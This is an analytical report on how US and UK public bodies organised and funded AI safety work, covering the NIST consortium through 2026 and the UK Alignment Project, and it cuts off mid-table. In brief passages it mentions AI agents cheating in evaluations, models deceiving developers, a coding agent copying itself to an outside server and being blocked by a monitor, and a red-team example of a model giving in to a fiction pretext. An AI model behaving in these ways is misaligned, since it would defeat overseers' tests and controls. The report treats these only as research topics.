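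By September 2025, Open Philanthropy had gone on to fund academics directly through its own call for technical AI safety research. TDAI (2025), a data institute at Ohio State University, reported that Huan Sun had won two of these grants, one to study how AI agents that operate computers can go against a user's intentions even when the instructions are harmless. Such grants commit no public money to a donor's priorities, but the donor chooses both the topic and the winners.

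## The US AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2023 to early 2025

While NSF was paying about $1 million for each of its safety projects, NIST asked organisations to work on AI safety for free and received more than 600 letters offering to help. The resulting consortium, AISIC, started in February 2024 with more than 200 members and had over 290 by December. Members joined working groups, commented on drafts and shared findings, but NIST's own staff seem to have written most of the guidance published in this period. It is hard to identify a finished document from 2024 that was mainly the consortium's work.

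### From the executive order to the launch

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required NIST to produce guidance on managing the risks of generative AI (systems that create text, images or sound), identifying AI-made content, and testing models for dangerous capabilities. On November 1, the US government announced the US AI Safety Institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit. On November 2, NIST (2023) called for consortium members and said it would rely heavily on industry and others to carry out the order.

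NIST's formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists nine tasks for the consortium. Several match the order's assignments, such as developing benchmarks for harmful capabilities and guidance on red-teaming. Others are broader, including working out what skills AI workers need, how people make sense of AI, and how the many companies behind an AI product depend on one another.

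NIST had run consortia before, mostly in biology. The slides for its workshop that November, *A USAISI Workshop*, cite Genome in a Bottle, a consortium that provides thoroughly studied human genomes as benchmarks. A laboratory can sequence one of these genomes and count its errors against the reference. Nobody had an equivalent reference for how dangerous or trustworthy an AI model is, so the new consortium first had to help decide what to measure.

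NIST first asked for letters of interest by December 2, 2023, but accepted them until January 15, 2024. It planned to choose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis, whereas NSF used expert review. NIST could still decline applicants. When it launched the consortium on February 8, there was about one member for every three letters received. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams so far. More organisations joined over the following months, including Queen Mary University of London, and membership passed 280 by June.

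### Who joined

NIST's launch list has 225 entries, but Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises red-teaming exercises, appears twice. Sorting the other names by type gives roughly this picture:

| Type of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% |
| Non-profits, including research institutes, hospitals and campaign groups | 48 | 21% |
| Universities and their research centres | 38 | 17% |
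| Industry and professional associations | 18 | 8% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% |

A few organisations would fit in more than one row, but moving them would not change the shares much.

The Commerce Department said that state and local governments were taking part in the consortium, but the list of members at launch included no city or county. The three government bodies on it were California's Department of Technology, Kansas's Office of Information Technology Services and the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

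Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the consortium, but Elon Musk's xAI was not listed as a member. Most of the other companies were not developing leading AI models. They included seven banks, the oil company BP, the tractor maker Deere and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. The non-profits included METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and civil rights groups such as the National Fair Housing Alliance. Their concerns were quite different. A fair housing group might worry that a model rejects tenants because of their race, while Apollo worries that a model might deceive its developers.

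The table also makes the members look more separate than they were. Microsoft owns GitHub, which has its own entry, and founded another member, the Frontier Model Forum, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Adding the dozen or so trade associations to the companies brings industry's share to about 58%.

### What members signed and contributed

Applicants had to send NIST a letter that named a contact person and described the role they wanted, their expertise, and any products, data or services they would bring. NIST told them to leave out trade secrets because it would not treat the letters as confidential. It gave qualifying applicants a standard cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and every member that could legally sign one signed the same text.

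Members could contribute expertise, data, models, infrastructure, or space for workshops and visiting researchers. NIST sought expertise in fields ranging from red-teaming to economics and psychometrics (the science of measuring mental abilities and traits). The notice set no minimum contribution, and NIST did not guarantee that it would use what members offered.

Members also paid a fee of $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. Even if all 290 paid, the fees would raise $290,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ one or two specialists. SEMATECH had charged each member at least $1 million.

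The larger cost was staff time, which NIST did not pay for. If a small charity sent an employee who cost it $100,000 a year to consortium meetings for half a day each week, it would use a tenth of that employee's time, worth $10,000 a year, or ten times the fee. That expense would matter far more to a charity with five employees than to Microsoft, so members did not have an equal chance to take part even though they joined on the same terms.

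As with federal grants, members could normally keep their employees' inventions but had to give the government a free licence. These terms mattered less than at SEMATECH, because AISIC worked mainly on guidance and tests rather than machines.

In its workshop slides, NIST promised openness about publication only "where possible". There are good reasons for that exception. For example, a detailed report on which questions about biological weapons a model answers correctly could help someone trying to build one. But withholding such details makes it harder for outsiders to judge how good the tests are.

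### Five working groups

At the November workshop, NIST proposed four working groups, on generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. By the time work began, NIST had dropped the society and technology group, given red-teaming its own group, and added one on safety and security, for a total of five.

This brought the groups closer to the executive order. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, a set of slides by NIST's chief AI adviser, described their purpose as carrying out parts of the order. Comparing the groups with the notice and with NIST's deadlines gives a fair idea of what each was supposed to help produce:

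| Working group | Intended results | NIST's deadline for related work |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | Advice on applying NIST's general AI risk framework to generative AI | July 26, 2024 |
| Synthetic content | Guidance and tools for authenticating, labelling and detecting AI-made content | Report by June 26, guidance by December 24, 2024 |
| Capability evaluations | Benchmarks and test environments, especially for harmful capabilities | July 26, 2024 |
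| Red-teaming | Methods and skills for attacking AI systems to find weaknesses | July 26, 2024 |
| Safety and security | Secure development practices, including for powerful general-purpose models | July 26, 2024 |

Some of the nine jobs in the notice, such as the one on workers' skills, had no group of their own.

Capability evaluations and red-teaming overlap, but evaluations measure what a model can do, while red-teaming tests its safeguards. An evaluation might give a model 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses with its safeguards switched off. A red team would leave the safeguards on and try to get around them. A model that can answer most of the questions may refuse to help when someone asks directly, then give in when the same person claims to be writing a novel. A developer needs both results to know how much danger the model poses.

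The deadlines left members little time. The July 26 deadline was less than six months after the launch, and NIST had to release drafts for public comment well before then. It published four drafts on April 29, when the consortium was less than 12 weeks old.

Organisations could join more than one group. White, Malaika and colleagues report that volunteers from LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for open-source AI, joined all five. If each of the 290 members had joined only one group, the groups would have averaged 58 organisations, so the actual average was probably higher. Smaller teams did some of the work. One trade association mentioned a "Task Force 5.1", which presumably belonged to the fifth group, and NIST later referred to a task group on chemical and biological security. The members did not gather in person until December, so the groups seem to have worked mostly online.

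### The December 2024 meeting

The consortium held its first plenary meeting at the University of Maryland, ten months after the launch. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three developments that members presented.

One was a voluntary reporting template that organisations could use to share how they manage the risks of generative AI. Using the same template makes their methods easier to compare. For example, if two hospitals both use it to report how they check a chatbot for invented medical advice, each can see whether the other has found a better method.

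Members also studied how to test whether AI models help people make chemical or biological weapons. They looked at what models can do, how an attacker might use them, and how to design the tests. These questions should be considered together because a high score on a biology test does not by itself show that a model makes an attack more likely. An attacker might already have the information, or might lack the equipment to use it.

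The third presentation was about preventing the misuse of models that companies run as online services. Members assessed the difficulties and suggested next steps.

The consortium's output was respectable for ten months of unpaid work, but most of it was preparation for later research. The reporting template was the closest to something an organisation could use, but NIST described findings about it and did not announce a finished form. NIST mentioned no separate result from the synthetic content group. The work on safeguards may have drawn on red-teaming, though NIST did not say which groups did that work. At the same meeting, members discussed research priorities for 2025.

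### Who wrote the guidance

Judging from the guidance documents that followed, the consortium's members seem to have contributed less to them than officials implied when they called the consortium central to NIST's work under the executive order.

NIST published its generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), on the July deadline. The profile describes 12 risks, such as invented information, leaks of personal data and help with making weapons, and suggests what organisations can do about them. It leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, which include much of what alignment researchers worry about.

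In the profile's acknowledgements, NIST thanked eight staff members and guest researchers and its Generative AI Public Working Group, which it had started in June 2023, eight months before it launched AISIC. The working group had concentrated on governance, the origins of content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents, and NIST built the profile's suggested actions mainly around these four subjects. Some organisations probably took part in both groups, and consortium members may have commented on the draft. The clearest connection between the consortium and the profile is that members designed their reporting template for it after NIST had written it.

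NIST's synthetic content report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), followed in November. It reviews two main ways to identify AI-made material. One is to record where the material came from, either in a separate data field or in a watermark hidden in the material itself. The other is to look for signs that an AI made it. The methods can support each other. For example, if a social media site strips the data field from an uploaded picture, a watermark in the pixels may survive. But NIST warned that researchers had not fully tested many of these techniques, and that most might be years away from widespread use on phones.

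*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) has six authors in NIST's publication record, all of whom appear in the report's own list of NIST staff and guest researchers. NIST also thanked "the community" but did not name the consortium. NIST's list of submissions shows that at least two consortium members, Adobe and the software trade group BSA, commented on the draft through the public process.

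It is harder to tell what members contributed to the misuse guidance. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before the change of administration. The second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), lists the institute as its author and names no individuals. The draft is for developers of powerful general-purpose models that criminals or hostile states might misuse. The institute asks them to identify and plan for the risks, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they have done.

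The institute was concerned with marginal risk, the extra danger that a model creates. For example, if an attacker with textbooks and a search engine has a 2% chance of making a weapon, and the model raises this to 3%, the marginal risk is one percentage point. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. The institute acknowledged that testers cannot easily imitate a determined attacker, and that some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run.

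The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group and consortium member, responded to the first draft in September 2024. Its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) asked the institute to work closely with Task Force 5.1 before finishing the guidance. Two of its staff, Abbate and Lekas, also wanted the consortium to "develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft". These requests suggest that the task force had not already played a large part.

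SIIA had also complained that the first draft dealt only with developers, although cloud companies, app makers and others affect how people use a model. The second draft has a section on what these others can do and a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The appendix came out a month after members had presented their research on that subject. The task group's work may well have contributed to it, but NIST credited only "a variety of stakeholders" with improving the guidelines.

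Consortium members still submitted public comments on NIST's guidance. The Center for Democracy & Technology called itself an active member in its formal comments on the second draft, CDT's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Organisations outside the consortium could also comment. The AI Alliance, an industry-backed group that was not on the launch list, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations on the first draft. Membership may have given organisations more conversations with NIST's staff, but they could influence the guidance without it.

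### Size and the influence of industry

With so many members, AISIC was probably better at collecting opinions than at doing research. If all 290 had contributed half a day a week, as in the earlier example, NIST would have had the equivalent of 29 full-time staff. But 290 people who each work half a day a week need far more coordination than 29 who work together full-time. Many would also have had nothing useful to add on a specialised subject such as virology.

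NIST had reason to accept this inefficiency because its guidance is voluntary and depends on banks, hospitals and software companies finding it practical. A small team of experts might design a better test that hardly anyone uses. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, praised the consortium in December for bringing such different organisations together. The smaller task forces were a sensible compromise, and the chemical and biological group produced some of the most specific work that NIST reported.

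The large share of companies raised a different concern, because they were helping an agency write guidance for their own products and had reason to prefer undemanding advice. At the launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the institute could not do its work "in a bubble separate from industry", according to PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety*. Testers do need the companies' models and technical knowledge, but NIST could have obtained both without giving companies a majority of the seats.

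*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, warns that including AI companies in the network might lead to "real or perceived industry capture". It suggests that companies could join as observers and work only with particular groups. AISIC instead made AI companies full members, though membership gave them no power to approve NIST's publications.

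SIIA's comments show how companies might use their influence. The association wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" if it had no technical instructions yet. It pointed out that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's voluntary guidance into law, as Colorado had done, so an impractical recommendation could later become a legal duty. The concern is reasonable, and the institute itself described many of the methods as immature, but the label would also help a company that did not want to do the work.

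NIST's staff kept control of the text, which was the best protection against industry's influence. But the more of it they wrote themselves, the less the government could present its guidance as the work of hundreds of organisations.

### Research money and the House letter

NIST also considered funding outside research connected to the institute, separately from the consortium. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST with concerns about scientific merit and transparency in how it would award this money. They wanted the institute to hold recipients to the same standards as other federally funded researchers.

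The dispute centred on RAND, a large research institute. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quotes an unnamed AI policy professional who objected to RAND taking government money for this work while also taking money from Open Philanthropy. The complaint resembles the one about NSF's safety programme, but NSF had held an open competition. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether an agency chose a recipient for the quality of its research or for its connections.

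The lawmakers also wrote that experts disagreed significantly about how to define and measure AI safety, according to a WIRED article republished by AIPressRoom. This disagreement makes open competition more important, because an agency that funds one group may also be choosing that group's definition of safety. It also makes competition harder to run, since reviewers may not agree on what good research looks like.

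NIST said it was exploring a competitive process. On December 19 it also asked the public for advice on how to evaluate and red-team AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted the request. RAND was later on the consortium's launch list, but that brought it no research money.

The committee's leaders still supported the institute after the dispute. In February 2024, Representatives Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, who had all signed the December letter, joined three colleagues in requesting an extra $10 million to establish it, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that four senators had requested the same amount in January.

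Congress provided up to $10 million that March, half of what NSF planned to spend on its two rounds of safety grants. The institute had to use this money to hire staff, test models and write guidance as well as support research. In April, more than 80 organisations asked Congress to fund NIST's AI budget request for the following year in full. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), BSA and the Center for AI Safety were among the five groups that led the appeal. All three belonged to the consortium, whose members were already working for NIST without pay.

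## How the US consortium became the NIST AI Consortium

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The consortium survived because its members had signed cooperative research and development agreements, which a separate law authorizes. Over the next 16 months, NIST changed those agreements and renamed the parent institute, but it published almost nothing about the consortium's work. In May 2026, it relaunched the group as the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from its name and its stated aims.

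### The March 2025 agreement

Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reports that groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pressed Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and make it permanent. In February 2025, Fortune discussed the possibility that the new Trump administration would gut the institute. But at his confirmation hearing, the incoming Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

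The repeal removed NIST's deadlines under the Biden order, most of which had already passed. Three days later Trump signed an order calling for AI systems free from "ideological bias". WIRED reported that in March NIST used this language in a new cooperative agreement for the consortium, asking the institute's partners to prioritise reducing ideological bias in the name of "human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Smith (2025), who criticised the changes, wrote that NIST had also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members.

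The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in what models produce, including bias related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new agreement left this out, along with tools for tracking misinformation, according to the trade magazine B&T. Members could still study these subjects, but NIST no longer asked them to, so B&T's description of the change as an instruction to avoid considering safety and fairness seems too strong.

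Smith calls the change short-sighted, and there is a good technical reason to agree. Checking whether a system is less accurate for some groups is ordinary measurement, whatever one's view of the politics of fairness. Suppose a medical chatbot gives correct answers to 96% of 900 English-speaking patients and 86% of 100 Spanish-speaking patients. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and a tester who reports only that figure will miss the gap between the two groups.

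*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape NIST's study of powerful AI systems, and that such tensions were not new there. The consortium had never been very free from political direction, since its original working groups closely followed Biden's order. That order had mostly specified which risks NIST should study, but the new agreement also discouraged attention to one kind of result.

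### The institute's new name

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the parent institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and its priorities also changed. In slides for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping people deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

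US CAISI still did work that most people would call safety research. It tested models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and studied how attackers hijack AI agents. Memoranda of understanding with some companies gave it access to their models before release and let it try to break the models' safeguards. These memoranda were separate from the consortium's agreements, so US CAISI could do some of its most important testing without the other members.

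### A quiet 16 months

The consortium was not accepting new applications when NIST updated its FAQ page on June 5, 2025. The page still described the consortium's goal as a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI", although NIST had reportedly cut "responsible AI" from the list of skills three months earlier. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST convene the group, which the plan already called the NIST AI Consortium.

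NIST created a new application page in December 2025 but did not formally reopen the consortium until May 2026. In its March 2026 slides, it counted more than 290 member organisations and listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future plans.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had been unclear what the group was doing, because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is a little harsh about 2024, when NIST described the consortium's first plenary meeting, but fair about the period that followed. NIST does not seem to have announced another plenary or any finished work by the consortium between January 2025 and May 2026.

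NIST's own statements also suggest a long pause. It called the consortium's research "ongoing" in its May 2026 notice, but two months later it told members that activities would "resume in earnest" in August. Some groups may have kept meeting privately.

During this time, NIST itself released draft guidance on automated tests of AI models and published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Its request for advice on securing AI agents drew about 400 submissions, more than the consortium has members, and over 1,700 people registered for a webinar on AI standards. NIST could evidently consult many people without the consortium. To justify its members' time, the consortium would have to do something that a public request for comments cannot, such as having members build a test together or share private data.

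### The May 2026 notice

NIST relaunched the consortium on May 29, 2026, with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In the notice that created AISIC, NIST (2023) had asked for expertise, data and models to help make AI safe and trustworthy. In the new one, NIST (2026) sought measurement techniques "to promote the development and use of AI", citing a 2020 law on AI research, Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan. In its accompanying announcement, NIST said the group would also help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem" and invest in science that uses AI.

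As in 2023, NIST selected applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, but it dropped the deadline and planned to review applications about twice a year. It also encouraged foreign organisations to apply. NIST screens applicants but does not rank them by the quality of their research.

NIST wrote in the notice that it might ask existing members to sign amendments reflecting the new direction, but wrote in the announcement that they must. A charity that had joined to work on safety therefore had to accept the new aims or, presumably, leave.

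Everyone who contributes to the consortium, even informally or briefly, must be named in their employer's agreement. If a university wants a virologist to help with one test, it must first get NIST to sign an amendment adding that person. This makes it easier to control who sees sensitive work but harder to bring in a specialist quickly.

NIST may also set up separate groups for national-security research. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice, explains that NIST alone would decide who could join and members would face extra security requirements. NIST left the rules for classified work until after the launch. Some separation is sensible because the consortium admits foreign organisations almost in order of application, but it also means some members will probably never see the most sensitive research.

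### Six task groups

NIST replaced the five original working groups with six task groups. Two of them continue projects that the agency had already started itself.

The first of these prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST hands over to private standards bodies. It focuses on how to test whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. For example, a hospital buying software to sort emergency patients could use such a standard to decide which tests to require from the seller. The standards body can still change the draft, so the group's influence depends on how much of its text the body keeps.

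The other group designs documentation cards, which are templates for recording basic facts about datasets, models, systems and tests. A buyer might learn from a card that a developer had tested a speech model only on adults, and decide not to use it in a school. NIST had published outlines for zero drafts on both testing and documentation by March 2026, before it announced the groups.

A third group works on annotation, the labelling of AI outputs by people, for NIST's programme on Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Annotation is hard because people can agree on most outputs and still disagree about which ones are harmful. Suppose two people each read the same 100 chatbot answers and label 20 of them harmful. If they picked only ten of the same answers as harmful, they would still agree on 80 answers overall. Two people who each labelled 20 answers at random would agree on about 68.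 The results of a test built on such labels would depend mostly on who did the labelling.

The evaluation and measurement group will list the main gaps and open questions in testing AI. NIST does not describe anything the group will produce beyond a set of priorities.

The fifth group is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). It works with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. They want language models that intelligence analysts can rely on, and will look for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, bad reasoning and attacks. The word "misinformation" is odd here, because the Action Plan had told NIST to remove references to it from its AI risk framework. BENGAL is presumably concerned with models that mislead analysts, a much narrower problem than false stories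 spreading online.

NIST is restarting the chemical and biological security group, whose members will share methods for measuring relevant capabilities and risks. It is the only group that NIST describes as a restart.

The old and new groups do not match exactly, but a rough comparison looks like this:

| Original area | Closest work in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | Annotation, documentation cards | Less general advice, more tools and templates |
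| Synthetic content | No task group | "Authenticating digital content" remains on a longer list of possible subjects |
| Capability evaluations | Evaluation methods, zero drafts on testing | Less emphasis on harmful capabilities |
| Red-teaming | Part of BENGAL | Attacks studied for intelligence work |
| Safety and security | Chemical and biological security | No group for secure development of powerful models in general |

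The longer list in the notice also includes health care, farming, energy, policing, cybersecurity and the monitoring of AI systems after release. NIST can therefore add groups later, but many of these subjects are about using AI in particular industries.

### What members may say

NIST's July 2026 guidance for members, *AI Consortium FAQs*, includes strict terms on publicity. The amended agreement allows members to make only one public statement about the consortium, which is that they are working with NIST on a new measurement science to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The text adds that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used, and refers readers to the two Federal Register notices.

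Members should make no further public statements, and NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" if they do. They may repost news about the consortium on social media only if it originally came from NIST. If they plan to publish an opinion piece, NIST asks them to send the draft for its public affairs office to review and clear.

NIST has a good reason to control publicity, because a company selling AI security software could advertise its membership as if NIST had approved its product. Membership is no evidence of approval, since NIST admits organisations that pass its screening and submit a complete application, and it estimates that the form takes about five minutes. Standard wording is also much easier to police than hundreds of different press releases.

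But the disclaimer already addresses most of this problem. NIST could require members to include it whenever they mention the consortium, and ban them from using NIST's name in advertising, without restricting what else they say. The actual rule restricts a complaint that a task group has stopped meeting as much as it restricts a misleading advertisement.

The rule might prevent public comments like those members have made before. In 2024 the trade association SIIA urged the institute to work more closely with the consortium's Task Force 5.1, and the Center for Democracy & Technology later called itself an active member in its comments on NIST's guidance. Both remarks go beyond the permitted statement. It is unclear whether NIST would object to them, or whether its review of opinion pieces covers everything members write about AI or only articles about the consortium. The answers do not mention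 research papers, so a researcher who wants to describe consortium work in a paper would need to check the full agreement.

The restrictions matter more because NIST discloses little about the consortium. Before the May notice, NIST promised on the consortium's web page that its work would be "open and transparent". On the current application page, it promises the full list of activities, goals and outcomes only to members, who cannot freely discuss the consortium in public. NIST could fix much of this lack of disclosure by publishing the list, while keeping the endorsement rule.

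### Since August 2026

The consortium was due to restart in August, but NIST does not seem to have announced a meeting, a new member or a finished document since then. The latest published membership count, more than 290, dates from March, before NIST reviewed the new applications and before existing members had to accept the amendments, so current membership could be higher or lower.

The most visible change has again been in vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and agencies began changing their language. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page that NASA later revised, notes the change in NASA's own communications. By September 30, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), and in October it changed the consortium's application page to match. The consortium now seeks members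 to help develop measurement science for "super intelligence".

AI researchers normally use that word for systems far more capable than people. NIST seems to use it here as a replacement for "AI", since it still asks for expertise in ordinary subjects such as data documentation, workforce skills and economics. The list includes interpretability and security vulnerabilities, but not safety or fairness. It also no longer includes red-teaming, which NIST had requested in 2023.

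### Measurement or safety?

Supporters of the change can argue that NIST has returned to what it does best. Its mission is to promote American innovation through measurement science and standards. In a keynote talk, NIST's Schlenoff described the agency as a "neutral convener" for people who disagree about AI. A shared test or documentation template could help a company whatever its views on the risks of advanced AI. The new groups also have more specific tasks than the old ones, which produced few finished documents.

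FedScoop instead saw the relaunch as part of a continuing shift away from safety under Trump. The changes to the agreements support this view, because NIST removed safety from the consortium's purpose as well as its name. Better measurement can still make AI safer, but that depends on what the consortium chooses to measure. For example, a task group could develop excellent tests of how much time AI saves on farms and learn nothing about whether a model deceives its users.

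Critics can also exaggerate how much safety research the consortium has lost. AISIC never had a working group on alignment, and NIST's generative AI profile left out speculative risks from future systems. The clearest losses are the work on fairness and synthetic content, and the group on developing powerful models securely. The chemical and biological group still exists, at least formally, and BENGAL may produce useful research on attacks and unreliable reasoning.

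NIST and the White House are also starting projects that may matter more than the consortium. In July 2026 NIST announced a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The White House has formed a Super Intelligence Force to work with six leading AI developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the plan may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. If they do, the largest developers could have far more influence over those standards than the charities and universities in the consortium.

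## The UK Alignment Project: partners, money and selection

UK AISI, the British institute, has paid outside researchers through grants, whereas NIST asks the members of its consortium to work without pay. UK AISI's largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which it launched on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million. In February 2026 the total rose to £27 million, and UK AISI announced grants for 60 of more than 800 proposals. Sixteen organisations, including UK AISI, back the project. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, but most of the other shares are not public.

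### The Systemic Safety Grants

UK AISI's first grant scheme focused on the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, banks and telecoms networks, rather than on the models themselves. For example, software that reads X-rays might do well in tests but make a hospital less safe if doctors gradually stop checking its results. The government announced the scheme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), UK AISI said it expected to make about 20 exploratory grants and to invite larger bids later.

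The fund totalled £8.5 million. A first phase of £4 million opened that October, with grants of up to £200,000, according to *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* (2024). Applicants had to be based in the UK but could have foreign partners.

Two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, ran the assessment. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist, and UK AISI picked the final 20. Twenty grants of the maximum size would have used up the £4 million exactly.

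Few of the winners were working on alignment. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham planned a way to investigate AI safety incidents, much as other industries investigate accidents. A team at Ulster University studied AI agents in judicial decision-making. An Oxford project on how AI should handle hard choices came closer to alignment.

UK AISI expected useful findings within 12 months. Individual teams may have published papers, but UK AISI does not seem to have published a report collecting the results or opened a second phase with the remaining £4.5 million.

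### The Challenge Fund

In March 2025 UK AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security, including misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical infrastructure. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could have supported 25 to 100 projects.

The fund was unusually explicit about additionality. On its *Grants* page, UK AISI asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have an incentive to claim this, and officials can rarely check it, but applicants at least have to explain why nobody else is paying for the work.

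The government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, according to *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (2025). Fourteen weeks after the launch, UK AISI was still holding a webinar for applicants and invited people to re-apply. The fund closed on 1 August. The notice on the government's tender website, Contracts Finder (2025), was last edited that October and lists no awards.

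UK AISI does not seem to have named any winners since. It may have made grants without announcing them, or it may have shifted its attention to the Alignment Project, which opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants from both earlier schemes to apply to the new one.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project offers cash, computing power, investment and expert help. Its backers fall into these groups:

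| Type | Partners | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | UK AISI, UKRI, ARIA | UK AISI gives grants and staff time and runs the programme; the size of each body's share is not public |
| Foreign governments and research bodies | Canadian CAISI, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Australia's AI Safety Institute | Funding; Australia's share is not public |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in computing credits from AWS; the size of the other two shares is not public |
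| Philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy | Shares not public; Renaissance helps administer OpenAI's grant |
| Investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Presumably venture capital; amounts not public |

Seven outside experts also advise on the project's direction. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both Turing Award winners, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research.

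The AWS credits were part of the original offer, described in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian institute, Renaissance, Sympatico and the Tactical Opportunities Fund joined in February 2026, when UK AISI announced another £12 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives its contribution as $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. That is 21% of the £27 million and nearly half of the new money. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), does not break down the remaining £6.4 million by source.

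It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes the computing credits. If it includes all £5 million of them, OpenAI's share of the remaining £22 million is about a quarter. Credits are valuable to a team that trains or tests models, but a mathematician trying to prove a theorem may have little use for them. The credits probably also cost AWS less than their face value.

Even the original £15 million, about $20 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, was large for this field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Transformer, which covers AI policy, gets most of its own funding from Open Philanthropy.

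The partners share one application process but do not pool all their money. Different funders can take on different projects under separate contracts. This helps because the funders work under different rules. Universities and non-profits typically get grants, while a company may get venture capital in exchange for shares. British subsidy law also limits grants to businesses, and UK AISI warned that businesses that had received more than £315,000 of such aid in three years might be ineligible. When UK AISI announced the 60 projects, it did not say which partner was paying for which.

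### How UK AISI planned to choose

UK AISI asked for research on two main questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. For example, if a coding agent might try to copy itself to an outside server, research on the first question might produce a monitor that blocks the transfer, and research on the second might produce a training method that keeps the agent from ever attempting it.

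UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the process. Applicants began with an expression of interest. They had 500 words for the problem and their proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. UK AISI checked that they were eligible and then assessed the proposal on five criteria:

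| Criterion | What reviewers considered |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the project would advance the programme's research priorities |
| Feasibility | Whether the plan was realistic for the time and budget |
| Innovation | Whether it went beyond small improvements to existing work |
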